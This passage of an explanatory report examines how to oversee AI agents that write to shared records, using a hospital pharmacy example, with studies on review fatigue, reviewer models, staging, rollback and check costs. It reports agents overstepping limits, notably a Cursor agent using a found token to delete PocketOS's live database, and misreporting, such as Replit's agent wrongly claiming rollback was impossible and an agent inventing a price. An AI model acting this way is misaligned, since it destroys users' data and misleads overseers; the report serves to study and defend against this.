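Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the model. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files were at risk might be more careful. But the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, while an entry of 200 vials looks like any other.

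The model also did less well on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier article, the model missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. For instance, a request to tidy up some code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

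That model works in two stages, which illustrate the trade-off between missed dangerous actions and false alarms that comes with any reviewer. A quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A slower second stage re-examines only what the first one flags. It cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%, but it also cleared some of the dangerous actions, raising the share missed to 17%.

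Permission requests often contain too little information for people to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that had harmed users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Such requests show the command but not what it will do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands.

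Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on software practitioners' views, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A pharmacist who has approved 500 stock entries in a row may still think the next 500 need review.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking people to review more actions can make an agent less safe, because each extra request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. It compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500, which most people would expect to be safer.

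### Plausible work and confident reviewers

People miss errors even when they have only a few pieces of work to review, so fatigue isn't the only problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

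Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had dealt with it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time went into repairing the code. Participants with more experience of the programming language did better, but those who often used AI agents did not.

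A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty.

Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them notice its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies of an agent that looks things up on websites, in which people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. When the agent couldn't find an aquarium's price for children, it often made up an estimate, and only half of the people who received an estimate noticed that it was made up. The researchers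 then compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between the designs.

In the last study, 12 people used an improved version of that list. They found errors faster than with the ordinary display, but their accuracy was about the same. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A better-looking review screen can therefore falsely reassure a pharmacy unless someone measures how many errors people catch with it.

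### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long had a second nurse check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* distinguishes independent checks, where the second nurse works out the answer separately, from "primed" checks, where the nurses confirm it together. If the first nurse says "that's 5 millilitres, isn't it?", the second is reviewing a proposed answer, much like a pharmacist who approves an agent's entry.

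The benefits of double-checking seem small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with a double check and 2.98 with a single check. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a later systematic review found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies it covered had not established whether the second check was independent.

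In an observational study of children in hospital, nurses nearly always did the required double checks but rarely did them independently, according to the abstract on IVTeam. The checks that weren't independent, called "primed" checks, had no advantage over single checks in the number or severity of errors. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If those checks prevented as many errors as in the classic comparison, 0.86 per 1,000 doses, each prevented error would take about 124 hours of checking. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different hospitals.

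Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* reports that errors were less frequent and less serious when nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it. The nurses may have paid more attention because they had a reason to ask for help, or those who asked may have been more careful in general.

Randomised evidence is somewhat more favourable. AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) describes a simulation in which two nurses identified errors more often than one. But a second person can check a mistake and still miss it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors made before the double check could still have been stopped, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

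Even people who know they are looking for errors miss many. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes an exercise in which hospital staff searched a room for planted hazards. Only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form, 60% noticed that the name on the wristband did not match the record, and 63% noticed that a drug had expired. Comparing two labels or reading a date is no harder than comparing a stock entry with a delivery note.

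### Corrections with the source on screen

The best results for human review come from a system that shows the reviewer the source. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, four clinicians at a New York hospital filled in a research database from patients' records. Each clinician entered the data by hand for ten patients and corrected MedGemma's entries for ten. The patients had a median of 279 notes each.

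For every value, the screen listed by date the notes the model had used. One click opened the full note with the relevant passage highlighted. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. Accuracy, judged against an experienced clinician's answers, rose from 68% (142 of 207 values) to 89% (185 of 207).

The largest gains in accuracy were for facts scattered across several notes. A person who searches by hand may stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention altogether, while the system brings the passages together. For facts that are easy to find, such as whether a patient smokes, the two methods were about equally accurate. The system also saved time, mostly by shortening the search. Finding the date of diagnosis took a median of 1.08 minutes by hand and 0.22 minutes with the system.

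The model by itself averaged 69% accuracy in a separate test of 12 variables, about the same as the clinicians who worked by hand. It returned nothing for three variables, which counted as 0%, and averaged about 92% on the other nine, so its main weakness was leaving values out.

That weakness is a problem for this kind of review because the person checking the model's work won't see a value that the model missed. The clinicians would have had to search the record for it, which is the work the system was supposed to save. The study was also small, with four participants and one clinician's answers as the standard. Two reviewers of the same patient gave the same answer only 70% of the time.

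The pharmacy has an easier task than the hospital because a delivery note is one page rather than 279. For each proposed entry, the screen can show the line from the scanned note, with its column headings, next to the effect of the change, such as "ceftriaxone 1 g: 40 vials, will become 240". Lines on the note with no matching entry should come first. The agent's explanation can stay hidden unless the pharmacist asks for it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that permission requests show whether an action can be undone, which would help a pharmacist decide which requests to check more carefully.

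### How much to send to a person

Suppose the pharmacy's agent makes 10,000 entries, 100 of which are wrong, and a pharmacist has to approve every entry. If the pharmacist catches 5% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 requests, they would find five of the 100.

Now suppose a reviewer model as good as Gemma 3 27B checks the entries first and passes on only those it flags. The pharmacist gets 342 entries, of which 85 are wrong. With a quarter of the entries wrong and the delivery note on the screen, the pharmacist might catch 51 of the errors, or 60%, the same rate as the staff who inspected the room. The pharmacist would find ten times as many errors while looking at about 3% of the entries. The rates come from very different tasks, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference is large enough that it would remain under considerably worse assumptions.

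The pharmacist never sees the other 15 errors, so the pharmacy still needs its random samples and its full check of drugs that patients can't go without.

The pharmacy can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors, as Ghafouri and Anthropic did, by mixing a few wrong entries into those sent for review and blocking them from the stock table. If a pharmacist catches 12 of 20, the true detection rate is probably between about 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish a pharmacist who reads the entries from one who approves them out of habit. The planted errors should include some missing lines and some correct-looking quantities from the wrong column, because using only obvious mistakes would make the review seem better than it is.

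## Holding writes back and undoing them

Checking a write before the commit matters more when the write is harder to reverse. If a pharmacy's agent records the wrong shelf for a box of saline, a technician can correct the entry in a few minutes. If it sends a wholesaler an order for 2,000 vials instead of 200, correcting the pharmacy's own table does not stop the delivery. The pharmacy can therefore check shelf locations later, but it should check an order before it goes out. Many other writes are reversible only if the pharmacy has arranged beforehand to keep the old data.

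### Keeping a proposal out of the live record

With staging, a rejected proposal leaves nothing to repair, because it never reached the live record. Railway, a company that hosts databases and other software, offers staging for changes to a customer's setup. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers collect their changes, compare them with the current setup and discard any they don't want before applying the rest.

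Holding writes back also delays correct entries. If the entry for a delivery of 120 vials of ceftriaxone waits overnight for a pharmacist, the reorder program reads the old count of 40 and orders drugs already on the shelf. Someone therefore has to decide on each proposal before the next program uses the row. The row may also change in the meantime, so the database should apply its commit guards when the proposal goes live, not when the agent makes it. If the agent's next task is to send 50 of the new vials to a ward, that transfer depends on the delivery entry, so a pharmacist who rejects the entry has to reject the transfer too.

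Software can test a command by running it on a copy of the database and listing the rows that changed. This helps most with long scripts whose effects are hard to predict from the text. But the copy may be older than the live data, in which case the real run can affect different rows. A copy also can't show how the wholesaler's system will respond to an order. If someone forgets to disconnect the copy from that system, the trial places a real order.

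A database *transaction* groups several writes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose the agent has added 120 vials to the row for ceftriaxone 2 g and needs to move them to the row for 1 g. It subtracts 120 from one row and adds 120 to the other. If the second step fails, the database cancels the first, and nobody sees a table with 120 vials missing. The database can't cancel writes this way after the transaction commits, and it can't undo actions outside the database, such as an email the agent sent between the two steps. It will also commit wrong writes if every step succeeds. Transactions work poorly with slow agents. If the database locks both rows while a model spends a minute on its next step, nurses have to wait to record a withdrawal.

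### Undoing a write after the commit

At 10:00 the agent adds 200 vials of ceftriaxone to the stock table, although only 120 arrived, and the recorded count rises from 40 to 240. Nurses take 30 vials before a pharmacist notices the error at 16:00, so the recorded count is now 210, but the shelf holds 130. Staff have also made 900 correct changes to other rows since the midnight backup, 600 of them after 10:00. The table below shows what each remedy would do.

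| Remedy | Ceftriaxone in the table afterwards (130 on the shelf) | Correct changes to other rows lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the row's previous version | 40 | 0 |
| Restore the whole database to 9:59 | 40 | 600 |
| Restore the midnight backup | 40 | 900 |
| Subtract 80 vials with a compensating write | 130 | 0 |

Only the compensating write gives the right count, because it keeps the nurses' withdrawals. But the pharmacist needs both the delivery note and the row's history to know that 80 is the right number. A restore requires only a time to go back to, so it is often the practical choice when an agent has damaged thousands of rows and nobody knows exactly how.

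Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends several ways to keep the history needed to undo writes. A journal records every operation before the system applies it. Versioned data keeps each earlier value. In an append-only log, nobody can overwrite an entry, so a correction is a later entry. Read-only backups protect against a program that deletes the history along with the data.

According to Railway's guide to its Postgres databases, an ordinary backup returns the data to the time the backup was made, while point-in-time recovery can return it to any moment in an archived period. Restoring a backup on Railway deletes all newer backups, which would be a problem if staff had picked the wrong date, so the company stages the restore for review and keeps the previous storage volume. If only a few rows are wrong, it is safer to load the backup into a second database and copy those rows across.

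Compensating writes can't reverse every effect of the original write. A refund returns the money, but the customer has still gone without it for a time, and a second email can't make someone forget the first. A compensating write can also contain an error or run twice, so it needs the same checks as any other write and its own request key.

People or separate software should handle recovery rather than the agent that made the mistake, because the agent may be wrong about the state of the record and do further damage while trying to repair it. Vanlightly describes two cases from 2025. An agent from the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, treated the command as a success and moved a user's files there one by one, which destroyed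 them. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it searched for the files in the folder that had never existed.

### Finding everything that used a wrong value

In the meropenem example, the wrong stock figure also led to a missed order, a wrong monthly report and bad advice from a second agent. Staff can find such effects with a *dependency log*, which stores the entries used each time a person or program produces something from the record. When staff discover the misread delivery note, a program lists everything that used the wrong stock entry, then everything that used those results, and so on until it finds nothing new.

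The next step depends on what the search finds. Software can recalculate the current stock figure and rebuild the monthly report from corrected data. The purchasing department can withdraw the second agent's advice if nobody has acted on it. For the missed order, a pharmacist has to decide whether to order urgently or borrow from another hospital.

The log of database reads wouldn't connect the stock error to the wrong forecast, because the forecasting program read the dispensing records, not the stock figure. The error affected the forecast only through the empty shelf. Someone who finds a long-standing stock error therefore also has to consider its physical effects.

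Deciding how much to log is also hard. If an agent reads 500 rows before writing one, a log of every read links the new row to all 500, and the new row will be flagged if any of them has a mistake, usually without reason. Asking the agent to name the rows it relied on gives a shorter list, but the agent may leave some out.

### Storing a statement without relying on it

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies staging, a check before risky actions and a dependency log to records that several agents share. The system separates storing a statement from relying on it. In the paper's running example, a customer-service agent looks up an order and notes that it qualifies for a refund. The note starts as tentative, which normally hides it from other agents.

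To commit the note, the system applies four checks:

1. The agent must be sufficiently confident, or the source must have high authority.
2. The statement must be valid at the present time.
3. It must not conflict with another entry. If someone committed a rival value after the agent began its work, the agent's write fails. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to a user for review.
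4. It must not rest on anything that is due for withdrawal.

While the note is still tentative, the system refuses irreversible actions such as paying the refund. The agent has to commit or abandon the note before it can try again. If the lookup later turns out to be wrong, the system traces everything that came from the note. It withdraws statements based on it, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and lists each action as either needing a compensating action or impossible to repair. The system only records that a compensating action is needed, and someone else has to carry it out.

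Li and colleagues tested five language models on 90 cases, 60 with a planted problem and 30 without, and then on 56 harder cases, most of which combined several problems. They compared MemTX with eight alternatives, including versions of published systems. The table shows the percentage of cases that each model handled correctly.

| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best alternative | MemTX, 56 harder cases | Best alternative |
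|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 76.8 |

The researchers also measured harm in 24 simulated refund episodes, counting irreversible actions based on a wrong value. MemTX was the only system that caused no harm under any of the five models. With GPT-5.5, the alternative that had matched it on the 90 cases caused harm in a quarter of the episodes.

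The whole test was simulated, with mock tools handling the refunds and emails, so no real record or customer was involved. The test's design also favours MemTX, because Li and colleagues wrote the cases and built each group of harder ones around a problem that one part of their system solves. The results show that the parts work as intended, but not how often a business would need them.

A pharmacy can learn more from the failures. In one group of cases, the agent copied private information into a shared summary without stating where it came from. Every model failed all of these cases under every system, including MemTX, because a log can't trace a source that nobody recorded. In another group, the system correctly refused an out-of-date write, but the agent tried again. The retry began after the newer value was in place, so the system no longer detected that the write was out of date. With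 three of the five models, these retries got past the protection in all nine systems.

Ordinary software should therefore record what the agent read, even if the resulting log is too broad, just as it should choose the request keys. A retry should keep the time of the original reading, so that resending an old value without a new reading doesn't make it look fresh.

### Whole tasks as transactions, and checkpoints

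*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on the information that agents keep between tasks. It finds that researchers concentrate more on collecting and retrieving this information than on governing or recovering it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability".

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) extends the idea of a database transaction to an agent's whole task, including its model calls, file changes and outside actions. The results become visible only if every required step and check succeeds. Otherwise, the system rolls back what it can and compensates for the rest.

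Their working system applies this to data analysis. It divides a task into short cycles in which the agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result. One of the validation tests uses a small second model to measure how much the evidence from the exploration supports the code. If the evidence makes little difference to the small model's confidence in the code, the code is probably a guess, so the system discards the attempt, removes it from the agent's memory and tries again, up to twice per cycle.

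On 104 data analysis tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 scored 74.6 with this system and 64.0 with Claude Code. With GLM-5.2 the gain was smaller, from 74.2 to 77.4, and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. On the environmental tasks, Qwen3.5 scored 90.0 with the full system, which discards failed steps, and 78.3 when those steps stayed in its files and memory. Claude Code scored 75.2 when it was run three times and the majority answer was used, so extra work alone doesn't explain the improvement.

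These tasks used real data files, but the agents only had to answer questions about them. Nobody else was changing the data, and no outside action needed reversing. The experiment is good evidence that an agent works better when its own failed attempts are cleared away, but it provides little evidence about repairing a live ledger.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's working environment, including its files, memory and available tools. The agent can resume from it after a crash. Sun and colleagues cite DeltaBox, a 2026 system that saves and restores this environment within milliseconds, which makes it practical to save before every risky step.

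Restoring the agent from a checkpoint doesn't undo the changes it made to outside systems, however. Suppose the pharmacy's agent saves a checkpoint, records a delivery of 120 vials and then crashes. When it resumes from the checkpoint, its memory shows the delivery as unprocessed, so it may record the same 120 vials again.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) saves a record of each outside action before sending it. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, the system marks it as unknown and does not send the action again. If the outside service supports receipts, the system can request one. Otherwise, it leaves the case for someone to resolve. Restoring an old checkpoint doesn't bring back permissions that someone has since withdrawn.

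Agent libOS completed all 33 tasks in a test of the full system, and Zhang ran another 42 trials with real language models. Zhang presents the results as describing the tested setup, not as rates to expect elsewhere, and says the system can't roll back irreversible outside effects.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its live database was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The most detailed accounts come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and from Abdelwahab at Railway, which hosted the database. Each company had a reason to stress the other's mistakes, but the two accounts agree on most of the facts.

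The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's test environment when a login problem stopped it, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The volume held the live data, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds.

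Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that nothing warned users of this. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that this option wasn't obvious when creating a token. On either account, the agent had access to live data that its task did not require.

Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but it carried out deletion requests from programs at once, so the agent's deletion lacked that safeguard. A Railway employee had already explained this gap in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, telling a customer whose volume was deleted on 13 April that the 48-hour window does not cover requests from programs. Crane's project rules had told the agent not to take destructive actions unless a user asked, but they did not prevent the deletion.

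Crane at first found only a three-month-old backup and restored it. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them. Full restores usually cause such mismatches because they return one database to an earlier state without changing the systems connected to it.

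Railway recovered the complete database from its own disaster backups, two days after the deletion according to Mallett (2026), *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Crane's post predates the recovery, so stories that rely only on it overstate the permanent loss. PocketOS presumably still had to merge any bookings made over the weekend into the recovered data.

Mallett also wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic made the model, and a separate company, Anysphere, developed Cursor. The distinction matters for deciding who could have prevented the deletion, because the model proposed the action, Cursor ran it, and Railway's software accepted it.

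Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and also delayed the deletion of backups. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply was that the two cases are very different, because Railway's safeguard protects against the deletion of a volume. An agent with ordinary database access could do equally serious damage, and this safeguard would not reverse it.

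### A lost season of Swedish television

The other widely reported deletion may not have involved an agent. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of The Challenge Sverige, a reality show for the Swedish channel TV4. Örn (2026) writes in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* that the newspaper's unnamed sources claimed the production company had given an agent access to the server holding the edited material. None of the reports identifies the agent or describes its permissions.

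TV4 first confirmed only a technical breakdown. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, points out that this early statement did not quite rule out AI involvement. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but its account comes from a named official, while the claim about an agent comes from anonymous sources. The incident is therefore not an established agent failure.

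The raw footage survived, so the production company can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. A working backup would have saved the original date, whether a person or an agent had deleted the files. The only way to know that a backup works is to restore it, and the pharmacy can do this every month on a spare database. Each test would show how long a real recovery would take. Comparing a few hundred restored rows with the live table, after allowing for changes since the backup, would show whether the copy is complete.

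## Working out whether a check pays

A check pays when it saves more than it costs, averaged over every write. A share *p* of all writes is wrong, and the check flags a share *s* of those. If catching an error avoids an average loss of *L*, the check gains *p* × *s* × *L* per write. On the other side, running the check costs *c* for every write. The check also flags a share *f* of the correct writes, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, and each of these false alarms costs *r* to look into. The check therefore pays when

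*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*.

The loss *L* is usually the hardest figure to estimate, and it depends on when the check runs. If an average wrong stock entry leads to two harmful uses that cost $10 each, a check before the commit avoids $20, while one that runs after the first harmful use avoids only $10. If the check delays correct entries, *c* should include the cost of that delay.

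### A reviewer model in the pharmacy

All the figures in this example are invented. The pharmacy's agent gets 0.3% of its entries wrong, and catching an error avoids a $20 loss. A reviewer model costs 1 cent per write, catches 85% of the errors and flags 3% of the correct entries. Each false alarm takes a pharmacist one minute, which costs $1.

The gain is 0.003 × 0.85 × $20, or 5.1 cents a write. The cost is 1 cent for the model plus 0.997 × 0.03 × $1 for false alarms, or 4.0 cents in total. The pharmacy saves a net 1.1 cents or so a write, or about $111 on 10,000 writes.

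About three-quarters of the cost comes from false alarms. In 10,000 entries, the model flags about 25 of the 30 wrong ones and 299 correct ones, so only one flag in 13 is a real error. The pharmacist may approve some of the real errors by mistake, and *s* should count only the errors that somebody corrects. If the pharmacist recognises 60% of the wrong entries that the model flags, *s* falls from 85% to 51% and the gain falls to 3.1 cents, which is less than the cost. The pharmacist has to recognise at least 78% of those entries for the check to break even.

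The model is also worth less if the pharmacy already has good fixed rules. Ghafouri's rules caught 71% of the planted errors. If the pharmacy's rules catch the same share, only 0.087% of the entries that reach the model are wrong, down from 0.3%. The model's gain falls to about 1.5 cents a write, but its cost stays at 4.0 cents because it wrongly flags just as many correct entries. The model then pays only when *L* exceeds about $54.

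This assumes the model still catches 85% of the errors the rules miss. That seems reasonable, since the majority of Ghafouri's reviewers caught about nine in ten of them. If the two checks tended to miss the same errors, the model would be worth even less.

A more sensitive model would not make the check pay, because even catching every remaining error would gain only 1.7 cents a write. Cutting false alarms helps much more. Anthropic's two-stage reviewer caught 83% of the real overreaching actions and flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. If the pharmacy's model had those rates and still cost 1 cent a write to run, it would roughly break even, with a gain and a total cost of about 1.4 cents a write.

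Having a pharmacist compare every entry with its delivery note costs far more: $0.50 per entry, at half a minute each. If the rules aren't in use and the pharmacist catches 80% of errors with no false alarms, the check pays only when *L* exceeds about $208. The table shows how this threshold rises when other checks remove errors first.

| Check | Error rate before the check | Cost per write, with false alarms | Pays when *L* exceeds |
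|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model alone | 0.3% | 4.0 cents | $16 |
| Reviewer model after rules | 0.087% | 4.0 cents | $54 |
| Pharmacist alone | 0.3% | 50 cents | $208 |
| Pharmacist after rules | 0.087% | 50 cents | $718 |
| Pharmacist after rules and model | 0.013% | 50 cents | $4,800 |

In the I-SPY COVID clinical trial, source data verification cost about $4,900 per corrected field, so it paid only if the average correction was worth more than that.

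The pharmacy should also run the calculation separately for different kinds of entries. A wrong count of disposable gloves might cost $5, which is too little to justify a check by either the model or a pharmacist. If a wrong count of meropenem costs $1,000 on average, having a pharmacist compare each entry after the rules have run saves an average of 70 cents per entry and costs 50 cents.

### Deming's rule for all or none

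The statistician W. Edwards Deming published a simpler version of this test for factories in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, it uses only the share of defective parts, the cost of inspecting a part (*k*₁), and the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part (*k*₂). The company should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is below.

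Deming's rule is the pharmacy's test with a perfect check, where *s* is 1 and *f* is 0. The test then becomes *p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*. The price of a replacement part isn't in the test because the company has to replace a defective part whether it finds the defect before or after assembly.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every incoming circuit for $0.30. Repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would have paid if more than 1% of the circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were. The company lost almost 30 cents on each circuit it tested, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. Checking every transaction paid, because 0.1% of them were wrong and the break-even rate was 0.05%.

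Checking a random sample of writes is never the best form of protection under these assumptions. If each check gains 1.1 cents on average, checking half the writes earns half as much as checking them all. If each check loses money on average, it is best to check none.

The rule covers only one kind of part, though, and it assumes that the company tests every finished product before passing it on and that a defective part makes the product fail that test. A stock table has no such final test, so *L* has to include the harm from errors that nobody finds for weeks.

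The error rate also has to be stable. According to SPC for Excel, "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is *in statistical control*, with defects varying only randomly around a constant rate. Companies therefore commonly accept deliveries from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspect everything from new or untrusted ones until quality improves (Baudin, 2017).

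An average can hide large differences between groups of entries. Suppose 95% of the pharmacy's delivery lines have an error rate of 0.1%, and the other 5%, from a wholesaler with a confusing form, have an error rate of 4.1%. The average is still 0.3%. Without the fixed rules, running the reviewer model on all 10,000 lines gains $111, as before. Running it only on that wholesaler's 500 lines gains about $329, because the model loses money on the other 9,500. The pharmacy should therefore apply the all-or-none rule to each group separately.

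### Rare losses that dominate the average

A few very expensive errors can determine whether a check pays. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 wrong entries cost $20 each, and the remaining one leads to a $50,000 loss, perhaps because a patient's treatment fails. The average loss, *L*, is then about $70 instead of $20. Running the reviewer model after the fixed rules pays when *L* is at least $54, so it is now worth running.

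The pharmacy probably wouldn't see this in its own records. Of its 120,000 entries a year, about 104 contain errors that get past the rules, and one in 1,000 of those errors is the expensive kind, which works out to roughly one every ten years. A given year has a 90% chance of containing none, so a manager who averages last year's losses will probably get $20 and reject the check. Estimates of rare losses therefore have to come from other hospitals, insurers or an analysis of what a wrong entry could set off.

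The check must also be able to catch the expensive errors. If detection rates differ by kind of error, the gain is the sum of *p* × *s* × *L* over the kinds. A reviewer that catches 85% of ordinary errors but never the rare $50,000 error gains only 1.5 cents a write, no matter how large that rare loss is.

The average loss is also the same for a sure loss of $50 and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000. A small business that could not survive losing $50,000 may sensibly pay more than $50 to avoid that risk, as people do when they buy insurance. Some hospitals will refuse to put a price on a patient's death, and may instead require a check for certain drugs.

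### When the error rate is uncertain

Uncertainty about *p* does not by itself change the decision, because both sides of the test are linear in *p*. The pharmacy should use the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the most likely rate, which can be far from the average. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.5%, the pharmacy can use 0.3%.

Suppose a new agent has an 80% chance of an error rate of 0.1% and a 20% chance of misreading a common form and getting 2% of entries wrong. Checking every write with the reviewer model, without fixed rules, loses 2.3 cents a write at the lower rate and gains 30 cents at the higher one. The average error rate across the two cases is 0.48%, and the average gain is 4.2 cents a write, so checking everything is worthwhile even though it will probably lose money.

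If the pharmacy knew the true error rate, it could run the model only in the bad case and gain an average of 6.0 cents an entry, 1.8 cents more than by checking regardless. Over 10,000 entries, the difference is worth about $184. A pharmacist could compare 300 random entries with their notes for $150. A rate of 0.1% would usually produce no errors in 300 entries, while a rate of 2% would produce about six, so the sample would nearly always distinguish the two cases. The sample barely pays for itself over 10,000 entries but easily does over a year.

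### What a sample with no errors proves

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen writes are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, 300 writes have a 5% chance of containing no errors, so someone who finds none in 300 can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, if *n* writes contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

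| Writes checked, all correct | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit rises if the sample contains an error. One error in 1,000 writes gives an upper limit of about 0.47%, and two give about 0.63%. It also rises if the person checking misses some errors. If a pharmacist spots only 80% of them, finding none in a sample of 500 writes rules out only error rates above 0.75%, instead of those above 0.6%.

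These limits explain why it is hard to prove that an error rate is below a low break-even rate. Without fixed rules, the reviewer model pays for itself when the agent's error rate is above about 0.23%. To be confident that the rate is lower and drop the model, the pharmacy would have to spend about $640 checking almost 1,300 entries by hand and find no errors.

Checking a sample doesn't correct the records outside it. According to one proposal for clinical trials, source data verification of under 8% of the data is enough on average. In the pharmacy, an 8% sample would be 800 of 10,000 entries. If the 10,000 entries had 30 errors, the sample would contain two or three, and about 28 would remain in the stock table. The sample gives a useful estimate of how well the agent works, but a nurse who looks up one of those 28 rows still gets the wrong number.

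### Sampling that responds to errors

A sampling scheme can also switch to full checking automatically. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposes this for clinical trials. One person enters the data, and staff verify only a sample of the records, using a method from quality engineering called a *continuous sampling plan*. The paper notes that there was no agreed way to measure the cost of double entry or the gain in quality. With a sampling plan, a trial team can calculate both and set the plan to meet its quality target.

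In the classic form of such a plan, staff check every entry until a certain number in a row are correct. Then they check only a random fraction until they find an error, at which point they go back to checking everything. The next table shows how a plan would work in the pharmacy if staff needed 100 correct entries in a row before checking only one in ten, and found every error in the entries they checked.

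| Agent's true error rate | Share of entries checked | Wrong entries left, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 13% | 26 |
| 1% | 23% | 77 |
| 2% | 46% | 109 |
| 5% | 95% | 25 |

Staff check few entries when the agent works well, which leaves most of its errors in place, but they soon end up checking nearly everything when it works badly. As long as the error rate is steady, the pharmacy is guaranteed that no more than about 109 entries in 10,000 will stay wrong, even if it doesn't know the rate in advance.

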